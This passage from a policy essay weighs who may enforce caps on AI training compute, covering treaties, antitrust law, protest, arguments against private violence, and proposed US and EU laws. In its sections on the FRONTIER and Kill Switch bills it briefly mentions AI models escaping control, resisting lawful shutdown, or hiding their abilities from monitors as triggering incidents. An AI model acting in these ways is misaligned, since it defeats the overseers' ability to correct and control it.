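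The paper also considers a group of five nations that could each alter the world's climate. Four agree to follow a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will do as it likes whatever the result. The paper suggests that the four might fairly exclude the fifth from the vote, since it will not make the sacrifice they are making, but excluding a nation from a vote is much milder than using force against it.

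A vote among only the companies still able to build large models would leave out those that could have built them but stopped trying because they thought it unwise. Perhaps everyone whom a training run endangers should have a say.

The same arithmetic applies to governments that enforce a cap. Suppose instead that the training run would do good, and that any one of five governments could stop it by cutting off the developer's chips. Each wrongly concludes 16% of the time that the run is harmful. If each acts alone, at least one stops a beneficial run 58% of the time. A majority vote would wrongly stop it only about 3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse, applied to blocking a good action instead of taking a harmful one, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. A government that wants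 to enforce a cap alone, against the judgement of other governments, has as much reason to doubt itself as a developer that wants to break one.

These figures assume that developers make independent errors, but developers read the same research and hire each other's staff. If all five made exactly the same mistake, the harmful run would go ahead 16% of the time whether they acted alone or voted. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online post, adds that sensible agents treat other people's inaction as evidence and so do better than the naive ones in the basic model. But real developers also want to make money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that AI firms can push most of the cost of carelessness onto their competitors, and that the curse would remain even if the firms were purely altruistic.

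History provides a more serious objection. Bostrom and colleagues accept that many advances came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed that the American position in Vietnam was hopeless, although most of the people who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rests its case against the principle mainly on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were so hostile to dissent that a tendency to act alone did some good. Mavericks are also most useful when other people can undo their mistakes. The historical record therefore supports leaving small experiments alone, but it is a much weaker reason to allow a training run that might end in catastrophe.

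### What treaties can do to outsiders

A contract between five companies creates no duties for a sixth company in the same country. A treaty likewise creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent, under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that governs how treaties work. *Article 34*, a chapter in a legal commentary, traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, but adds that the rule is not absolute.

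Under Article 38 of the Convention, a treaty rule can become binding on states outside the treaty as customary law. Custom requires a widespread practice that states follow because they believe the law demands it, and a state that has objected from the start can usually escape it. No binding cap on training compute is in force anywhere, so states have no practice that could become custom. A treaty on caps would bind its member states, which would apply it to companies through their own laws. A developer based in a state that had not joined would therefore have no duty under the treaty.

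Members of an agreement can nevertheless restrict what outsiders have access to. The United Nations (1995) Fish Stocks Agreement covers fish that move between national waters and the high seas or migrate over long distances. Where a regional organisation manages a stock, only states that join it or agree to apply its rules may fish that stock. Lawyers have disagreed about whether this breaks the rule on non-parties. A state that never signed the Agreement can argue that it has not given up its right to fish on the high seas. The members can answer that this right always came with a duty to cooperate in conserving the fish.

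The Agreement also bars the insiders from shutting out a state with a real interest in the fishery or discriminating against it. When they decide what a newcomer may catch, they must consider the state of the stock, the newcomer's needs and its contribution to conservation. A cap agreement with similar rules could answer much of the complaint that established developers were protecting their lead.

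The fisheries access rule itself is harder to apply to compute, because chips are private property and not a common stock like fish on the high seas. Members could decide who receives chips they have not yet sold, but the rule gives them no claim to chips already in an outsider's data centre.

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is closer to that position. *Article 4*, the trade rules published by the United Nations Environment Programme, required members to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from outsiders in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and could not give new subsidies for exporting the equipment. An outsider could still make the chemicals at home, but it lost a large market and many of its suppliers. In terms of the two-developer game,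 the members made staying out less attractive without closing any factories by force.

The Protocol also allowed members to trade with a non-party if they found that it fully complied with the limits and had submitted data to show it. Members applied this exemption to Colombia, according to UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*. A country could therefore avoid the trade restrictions without joining. A treaty on compute could similarly let members sell chips to a non-party whose training runs verifiably stayed below the cap. That would suit a government willing to limit training but unwilling to join the treaty.

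Drafters of other agreements have also taken an interest in trade limits. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements*, a briefing on a proposed plastics treaty, recommends that negotiators consider banning all imports from non-parties of the plastics the treaty covers, to discourage free riding. Such rules work only if members control enough of the trade. If most of the world's chip makers stayed outside an agreement on compute, trade limits would mainly deprive its own members of chips.

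### The seizure of the *Estai*

Canada tried stronger measures in 1995. According to *Spain v. Canada, No. 96 (International Court of Justice)*, a summary on a shipping-law website, the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) had set that year's turbot catch at roughly half the previous year's. It gave Canada 60% of the total. The European Union belonged to NAFO but used the organisation's objection procedure to reject its small share and set itself a much larger one. Spanish boats kept fishing just outside the 200-mile zone where Canada controls fisheries.

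On 9 March 1995, Canadian officials boarded the Spanish trawler *Estai* about 245 miles from the coast, after a radio warning and then warning shots. InforMEA, a database of environmental law, records that they seized the ship and arrested its master. Canada had released the trawler by the time Chatterjee (1995) reported on the dispute eight days later in *Canada averts fish war but nets evidence against Spain*. He wrote that Canada had caught the trawler breaking international fishing agreements, and that similar conflicts were almost certain as stocks shrank.

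Spain sued Canada at the International Court of Justice. But Canada had prepared for this by withdrawing its consent for the court to hear disputes about its conservation measures in the area. The judges decided by twelve votes to five that they had no jurisdiction, according to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 4 December 1998* (1998), so they never ruled on whether the seizure was lawful.

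The seizure did get results. In April 1995 Canada and the European Union reached a settlement that put observers on the boats, and Canada dropped its case against the *Estai*. States completed the Fish Stocks Agreement that August, after two years of talks and soon after Canada had acted without consent. The Agreement allows members of a fishery organisation to board ships from states outside the organisation, but only if those states have joined the Agreement and so consented to boarding in advance.

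Supporters of force can say that the stock was under pressure and that Canada did little lasting harm. But Canada held the largest share of the quota it was enforcing, and it had made sure no international court would review what it did. If the country with the most advanced AI industry seized a rival's chips to enforce a cap, the rival would have the same reasons to suspect its motives. The case is also a weak precedent for acting against complete outsiders, since the European Union had joined NAFO and was opting out of the quota, as NAFO's rules allowed.

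### The letter and the accord of 2026

AI developers have so far agreed to very little. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the prospect of AI systems taking over AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Of the signers, 867 gave their names, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026). They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

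The letter's signers want the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints the full text and welcomes it as groundwork for a later decision. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but neither promised to limit its compute. A signer could later reject a particular cap without breaking a promise, but would find it awkward to argue that no cap could ever be necessary.

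In a September letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the politicians who led the writing of three state AI laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The letter was not legally binding.

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of its text. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole system. The signers add that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The accord sets no limit on training compute, so a company could pass every audit and still train a model of any size.

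The accord does not create enforceable duties either. It adds no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also leaves open who the auditors will be and how they will test models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies points out that the signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and that the word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly.

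Trump called the accord morally binding, which is partly right. The signers declare that their companies are committed to the controls, and breaking a public commitment can be wrong even when no court will enforce it. But the commitment covers only those companies, so it does not bind a developer that stayed out. The accord would not justify forcing a cap even on the developers that signed.

Developers that doubt the need for a slowdown can point to the accord as their alternative. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step in a statement that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints. He wrote that the controls and audits should give people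 more confidence that each lab's technology will work as intended, but he did not mention a common limit on speed. xAI also signed, although thezvi found the company's staff conspicuously missing from the July letter.

Some people with doubts about a slowdown have still supported planning for one. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, signed the letter while saying he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but he thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. Another OpenAI signer said he opposed stopping AI development and would fight a permanent pause.

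Other developers object mainly to slowing down alone. Axios reports that American companies fear China would take the lead, as Chinese developers release increasingly capable models that anyone can download. In the two-developer game, they fear scoring 1 while their competitor scores 4. A reliably verified pact that included the Chinese developers would address that fear. It would not satisfy a developer that thinks the race is safe and expects to win it, because that developer believes it would give up something valuable for no benefit.

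## What may rivals, suppliers and private citizens do on their own?

A private party may refuse on its own to deal with a developer that rejects a cap on training compute. It may also criticise, sue or protest against the developer, but it may not use violence. The hardest cases are those in which several powerful companies agree to cut off the same developer. American courts have treated such agreements as a kind of private government and usually forbid them, even when the cause is good.

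### What a cloud company can see and cut off

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could help enforce a cap. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify what customers are doing, and in some cases cut them off.

A cloud provider can check a cap on training compute more easily than most other safety rules, because it already has its customers' bills and basic technical data on how they use its hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell a large training run from the use of a finished model, and to estimate how much compute the run has used. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million hours of H100 time, whether the customer uses 10,000 chips for a month or 20,000 for a fortnight. But without access to the customer's code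 and data, the provider can't find out what the model learned from or whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities.

A developer could still try to divide the run between two providers. Each would see 3.5 million hours, half the cap, and they would have to compare records to notice the breach. The developer could also move to a country with laxer rules. Some leading developers run their own data centres, so they would be policing themselves. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to cover a company's internal use of compute, but someone outside the company would have to check that it complied.

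Cloud providers could act as enforcers by denying compute to an unlicensed developer or disabling a system that was breaking the rules. Heim and colleagues compare this with the duties of airlines, which must refuse to board certain passengers, and of banks, which must act against money laundering. Governments make those rules and companies apply them. A cloud company that enforced a statutory cap would have the same kind of authority.

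Without a statute, a cloud provider can limit a customer's training compute only through the contracts it chooses to sign. It may write a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP into its next contract, and a customer who dislikes the limit may look for another provider. It may not break an existing contract that contains no such limit. A chip maker usually has even less control, because it has no say over what buyers do with chips they already own.

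### One refusal and a joint refusal

In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the US Supreme Court confirmed that a private business acting alone may generally choose whom to deal with, as long as it is not trying to create or keep a monopoly. European law is stricter with dominant companies, which must sometimes supply customers they would rather refuse. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the European Commission has just adopted new guidance on unlawful exclusion by dominant companies.

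These exceptions matter because Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and also build AI models. If, for the sake of safety, one of them turned away a developer that refused limits, it might also be getting rid of a competitor.

A joint refusal, which lawyers call a group boycott, is much more likely to be illegal. Suppose five leading developers keep their training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP and a sixth will not. The five tell chip makers and cloud companies that they will stop buying from any supplier that keeps serving the sixth. If only one supplier refused to serve the sixth developer, it could buy from another, but if they all refuse, it has no supplier left.

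### The dressmakers' boycott

The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). The Guild's 176 manufacturers designed and made women's clothes, and other firms sold cheaper copies of their designs, which no patent or copyright protected. The members called this "style piracy" and agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked copies. In 1936 they sold more than 60% of all women's garments with a wholesale price of $10.75 or more, so most shops needed their goods. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because of the threat of losing those goods. Textile makers joined in by selling cloth only to manufacturers who supplied cooperating shops.

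To enforce its rules, the Guild also registered designs, sent "shoppers" to inspect the shops' stock, and ran trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It audited its members' books and fined violators. It gave manufacturers the names of cooperating shops on white cards and the names of the others on red cards.

The Guild argued that its conduct was reasonable and necessary to protect the trade against copying. The Court held that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, was right not to hear much of the evidence for this claim, because the Guild aimed to destroy a competing kind of business. It called the Guild "in reality an extra-governmental agency" that made its own rules and punished people in its own tribunals. The Court added that even if copying had been a legal wrong in every state, the members could not have combined to suppress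 it in this way.

A private compute cap would need much the same procedures. The five developers would have to agree on how to count FLOP, inspect data centres, settle disputes and punish suppliers who broke the agreement. The sixth developer is also in a better legal position than a company that commits a recognised wrong, because no law forbids its training run.

The five could cite *Millinery Creators' Guild v. Federal Trade Commission*, a parallel case about hats, in which the appeals court remarked that a boycott meant to prevent an illegal act "may be unobjectionable." That would help them only if a statute already made the training run illegal, and the Supreme Court's reasoning about the dressmakers largely undercuts the remark. They could more plausibly argue that judges now condemn fewer joint refusals without a full inquiry than they did in 1941. But in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers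 v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court still singled out boycotts in which powerful firms cut off a competitor from something it needs, and advanced chips would surely count.

### When rivals agree to slow themselves down

The five would have legal trouble even if they left the sixth alone. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits and harms to competition, but condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. A pact to pause training looks like such an agreement, since competitors would be promising each other not to develop products.

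The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pact. Under a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause work on it, and others would pause work on similar models until somebody had fixed the problem. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and considerable risk if they sign a binding agreement. The risk falls in between if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause effective would also prove to a court that the companies had made an agreement.

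Safety might not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people outside the market. But to find out, a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

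That risk became real on 18 September 2026, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The subscribers claim that the companies' leaders agreed to a slowdown when they publicly welcomed Dario Amodei's call for one six days earlier, and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a conspiracy. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has let competitors lobby together for laws that would hurt their rivals.

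American officials have mostly opposed an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their views. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. By mid-September no company had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Both had in mind something like the department's 2014 policy on cybersecurity, which lets companies warn each other about threats. A warning about a flaw in a model fits that policy well, but an agreement on how fast to train the next model does not.

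Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but would welcome official guidance. But guidance would not bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. EU treaties forbid companies from making agreements that limit production or technical development, unless the agreements bring benefits that consumers share and that a milder restriction could not achieve. The European Commission is not known to have explained how this applies to an AI safety pact.

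Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would go further by protecting agreements between companies to delay or limit AI training to reduce listed dangers, including biological weapons and loss of human control. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost solely to reduce those dangers. The department could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the danger.

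The bill would clearly help five companies that wanted to limit their own training, but it is less clear whether it would let them cut off supplies to a sixth that refused. The bill rules out boycotts in the part on sharing information but not in the part on limiting training, and it does not specify that companies may limit only their own training. Suppliers who cut off a developer for refusing could therefore claim protection. Courts read exemptions from competition law narrowly and might well reject the claim, but Congress could settle the matter by extending the ban on boycotts to both parts.

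### Safety or a moat?

Challengers fear that the leading companies would use a cap to stay ahead. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver." Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said in September 2026 that he personally found it deeply suspicious for companies to seek an antitrust exemption while also asking for new regulations, which he said keep newcomers out (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts said industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competitors.

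The leading companies can reply that they have asked for much less. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company did not need to wait for any exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A cap on the largest runs would also restrict the leaders first, because they have enough chips to exceed it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors advised on the Schiff–Banks bill, adds that small companies would gain from legal protection too, since they can least afford the lawyers they now need before cooperating.

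This is a reasonable defence of a pact that limits its own members, who lose sales as a result, but a poor one of a boycott, which costs the members little and may bring them the excluded company's customers. Even sincere members would have a financial interest in ruling against the competitor they were judging.

### Customers, shareholders and staff

Citizens have milder ways to press a developer to accept a cap. They can sue it, although they normally can't sue for damages until harm has occurred. They can also stop buying its products and urge others to do the same. They have much more legal freedom than competitors do. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected a peaceful boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county, who sought equal rights rather than a larger share of the market.

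Shareholders own part of the company, so its decisions are partly theirs. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded enough other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. The same campaign would fail at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Shareholders who expect to profit from a large training run may well want it to go ahead.

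Staff have more power, because a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Employees can also use this power to defend a company's leadership. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days.

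A strike or a mass resignation could stop a training run, but it isn't coercion in the sense used here, because the company has no right to its employees' labour beyond what their contracts promise. Strikers take a risk, since American labour law protects strikes over pay and working conditions but probably not strikes over a product's danger to the public. Secretly damaging the run would be quite different from withholding work, because the company owns the chips and the model.

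### Blocking the door

Some protesters have gone beyond withholding. Members of a group called Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and police arrested several of them. Blocking the entrance is coercion, though mild, because the company and its staff have a right to use it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that civil disobedience can sometimes be justified. He meant a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, intended to persuade the majority to change a law or policy. By acting openly and accepting arrest, the protesters show that they respect the law in general and leave the decision to others. A blockade that holds up an AI developer's staff for an hour can fit this description. A blockade meant to last until the company gave up its training run would not, because the protesters would be imposing the compute limit themselves.

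A hunger strike, such as the one Guido Reichstadter began outside Anthropic's office in September 2025, takes nothing from the developer. One online commenter called it borderline violent because a death would leave the people building AI with enormous guilt. Guilt can be very hard to bear, but nobody has a right to be spared an appeal to conscience.

### The case against private violence

Many people who consider AI a threat to everyone's life still reject violence against developers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, called in 2023 for states to impose a worldwide halt on large training runs, by force if necessary, but has rejected violence by individuals. A critic might find this inconsistent and ask why, if a developer really is about to kill everyone, its victims should wait for the government.

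The online essay *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues against violence solely on the basis of its consequences. Thousands of researchers in many countries work on AI, so violence against some of them would move the work to better-guarded places without stopping it. Frightened executives would probably speed up their work, and would keep outside auditors away, citing security. Governments would treat concern about AI as a security threat, and officials would stop meeting people who argue for limits. China's government in particular would refuse to deal with a movement it associated with violence, which could end any hope of an international agreement.

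These predictions are plausible and are reason enough to reject violence, but they could be wrong. One commenter doubts that the whole movement would be blamed, because radical environmental groups have done little harm to the reputation of ordinary climate campaigners. If the case against violence rested only on predictions, anyone who predicted something different would feel free to ignore it.

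Another objection to private attacks is that the attacker has no fair way to establish the facts. The developer cannot answer the charge, nobody else checks the evidence, and there is no appeal. The risk of a mistaken attack also grows with the number of people who might act alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If 1,000 people each had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly concluding that violence was justified, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would do so. Courts are often wrong too, but they hear both sides before they act and can correct some of their mistakes afterwards.

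### Locke and Kant on who may enforce

John Locke thought that where there is no government, everyone has a right to punish wrongdoers. In the *Second Treatise* he gave practical reasons for handing this right to a public authority. People are biased in their own favour, and anger makes them punish too harshly. They also need a settled law, an impartial judge and enough power to enforce the judge's decisions.

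Locke left an exception for emergencies. If a robber with a sword demands your purse, you may kill him, even if the purse is nearly empty, because no court can give you back your life. But if a man refuses to return £100 that you asked him to hold, you may not hurt him, although you stand to lose far more money, because a court can get it back.

Locke's robber leaves his victim no time to appeal to anyone, but developers plan large training runs months ahead, so courts and legislatures can act before they start. A campaigner therefore can't claim this exception just because no court could repair a catastrophe that killed everyone. Even if Congress has had its chance and passed nothing, losing an argument before a legislature is different from having no legislature. Locke also allowed people to resist a government that betrays their trust, but he left that judgement to the people as a whole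 and did not think a few individuals could make it for them.

His argument still depends partly on human failings, so much of it would not apply to an enforcer who was perfectly fair and well informed. Immanuel Kant's argument in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) covers even that enforcer. He held that people without a public authority would wrong each other however good they were, because each would act on what seemed right to him and force others to submit to it. On his view, nobody has the standing to bind others by his own will alone, and only a law made in everyone's name can do so. A campaigner who attacked a developer would therefore be claiming an authority he does not have, even if he were right about the danger.

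This is a reason to reject violence on principle as well as for its consequences. The principle still allows defence against an immediate attack, which Kant also accepted, and all peaceful ways of withholding cooperation. Employees who resign and customers who cancel do not claim to govern anyone, whereas the dressmakers' guild did. The Supreme Court objected to the guild for that reason, which Kant would have recognised.

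Some people will find Kant's view too strict, because it would be hard to tell a campaigner he must leave the matter to the authorities if he knew for certain that a training run would kill everyone and that no government would act in time. But nobody knows this about a real training run, and anyone who feels certain of it has good reason to distrust the feeling.

Kant's argument doesn't give the developer much support either, because a developer that decides by itself how much danger others should live with is also imposing its private judgement on them. Kant's remedy would be a public law that binds both the developer and its critics.

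## What may a government do to a developer under its own law?

A government may cap training compute by law and punish a domestic developer that exceeds the cap, as long as the rule is clear, officials have to give evidence for their decisions, and an independent court can correct those decisions. No government has passed such a law. The European Commission can act against models on the market but not against training, and the American bills that would regulate training will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

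### What public authority adds

A legislature can make a general rule that people may have to obey even when breaking it would hurt nobody. The police may fine a driver who runs a red light on an empty road, because traffic lights would work badly if every driver decided when they applied. For the same reason, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could bind a developer whose training run happens to be harmless. A right of defence alone gives much weaker grounds for stopping that run, because a defender has to be right that the particular person she acts against is a threat.

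A legislature can also set a compute limit even though nobody can prove that 10²⁶ FLOP, say, is a better limit than 5 × 10²⁵. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people who disagree about justice still need a common decision, and that majority voting respects them by giving each person's view equal weight. A developer that loses such a vote has to accept the result, but it is not simply obeying its competitors.

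Officials are also better able to find out the facts, because they can demand documents, question staff under oath and inspect a data centre. Unlike a campaigner acting alone, they can give the developer a hearing and an appeal, and voters can remove a government that abuses its powers.

The US Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). During a smallpox outbreak, the city of Cambridge required adults to be vaccinated. Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him $5. He offered evidence that vaccination was useless or dangerous, but the Supreme Court held that the legislature could choose between competing medical theories. It added that courts could intervene if a state used this power arbitrarily. A compute cap would rest on weaker evidence than the vaccination requirement did, because smallpox was already killing people.

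Twenty-two years later, in *Buck v. Bell*, the Court relied on Jacobson's case to uphold the forced sterilisation of a woman whom Virginia had labelled feeble-minded. She had received a hearing and an appeal. A government can do great wrong even when it follows its own procedures, so a law has to limit what officials may do as well as how they do it.

### An emergency order against a training run

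The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the clearest American proposal to let the government stop a particular training run. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if that activity presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 23 July 2026 and lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

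That phrase covers a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The risk must come from the model helping someone make a weapon, doing something like a cyberattack or a murder without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers, who would have 72 hours to refer a dangerous model to the Secretary.

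The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too close to allow it. If the order reached the developer on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April. A final order issued that day would last until 14 July, and the Secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time by making a new finding.

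No court could suspend the provisional order before the final order was issued, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day could reach court about a week sooner, because the Secretary would have to issue a final order by 7 April or let the provisional one lapse. The court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

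An order would also bind anyone who knew about it and joined in the forbidden development, probably including a cloud company that kept supplying the chips. The order would cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not evade it by renaming the model.

Such an order is still not a cap on training compute, because it applies to one developer's dangerous model and not to every run above a certain size. A developer that had refused a request to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP could lawfully continue until the Secretary found something dangerous about its model. The bill's definition of a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations might delay the Secretary further. A developer could argue that its new model does not count until the run passes that threshold, which would take about a month with 100,000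 H100 chips. A court might reject the argument, since the bill is plainly meant to cover development, and Congress could easily prevent it by including planned runs in the definition.

The bill also requires less of the Secretary than the philosophers' conditions for defensive force would. The Secretary would not have to weigh the model's benefits, and could issue an order even if a milder correction were available. Suppose an order leaves 100,000 chips idle for 45 days. At $3 per chip-hour, the lost computing time is worth about $324 million. If a life is worth $10 million, an order that prevents an incident with 50 deaths is worth that cost only if the incident was at least 65% likely. For a disaster with a million deaths, a chance of 1 in 31,000 would be enough. The bill requires a "foreseeable and material risk" but doesn't specify a probability.

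### A shutdown after something has gone wrong

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is mainly about models already running. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down and cut off users. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents, such as a model resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage that nobody intended.

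The list of possible orders is open-ended, so a government lawyer could argue that it includes stopping a training run. But every listed action concerns a running system, and a court might well limit unlisted orders to running systems too. The bill also covers only companies that offer AI to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it would not cover a company training its first model in private.

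A government that waits for an incident could act too late to prevent most of the dangers that a cap is meant to address. The bill sets a low bar for some incidents, though, since a model that pursues a goal its developer never intended could count as one. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill requires the Secretary's order to be proportionate to the incident and requires inspectors to check that the company has obeyed it. However, the order has no end date.

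Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that a federal cybersecurity agency would work out exactly which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. The starting threshold is a training cost of more than $100 million at cloud prices. At $3 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 33 million hours on an H100, or roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If chip time became cheaper, the same money would buy a larger run, so the compute threshold would rise without a change in the law.

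### The bill that would cap training

Of the three American bills, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains a true cap. According to The Standard, its pause would forbid companies to start training runs of 10²⁵ operations or more, to modify or fine-tune systems of that size, or to release any they had not yet released. No official would have to find that a particular run was dangerous. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that companies would need authorisation to develop such models after the pause. The new department could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected or disabled.

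The pause lasts until the new department has its staff and rules, so it has no fixed end. A Congress that refused to fund the department, or a president who was slow to appoint its leaders, could keep the pause going for years without a vote to extend it. Ending the pause on a set date unless Congress renewed it would prevent this.

Some people in the industry would accept these terms. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporters who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but describes the bill as unlikely to pass Congress.

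### What the European Commission can do

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. It can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale, or have it withdrawn from the European market. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

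None of these powers lets the Commission forbid a training run. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be before training is finished. But the Act generally does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could therefore train a model of any size in Europe, use what it learned and sell the model elsewhere. It would not have broken a limit on training, but it would lose European customers, which might be enough to deter it.

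| Law or bill | When officials could act | Could they stop training? | Main penalties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, for one developer's model | $10 million per violation per day; 10 years in prison | In committee, with a rewrite under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After an incident | Probably not | $20 million a day | Not law |
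| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | From the start of the pause | Yes, from 10²⁵ operations | 20 years in prison; loss of the right to operate | In committee |
| EU AI Act | When a provider breaks its duties or a model poses a serious risk | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | In force |

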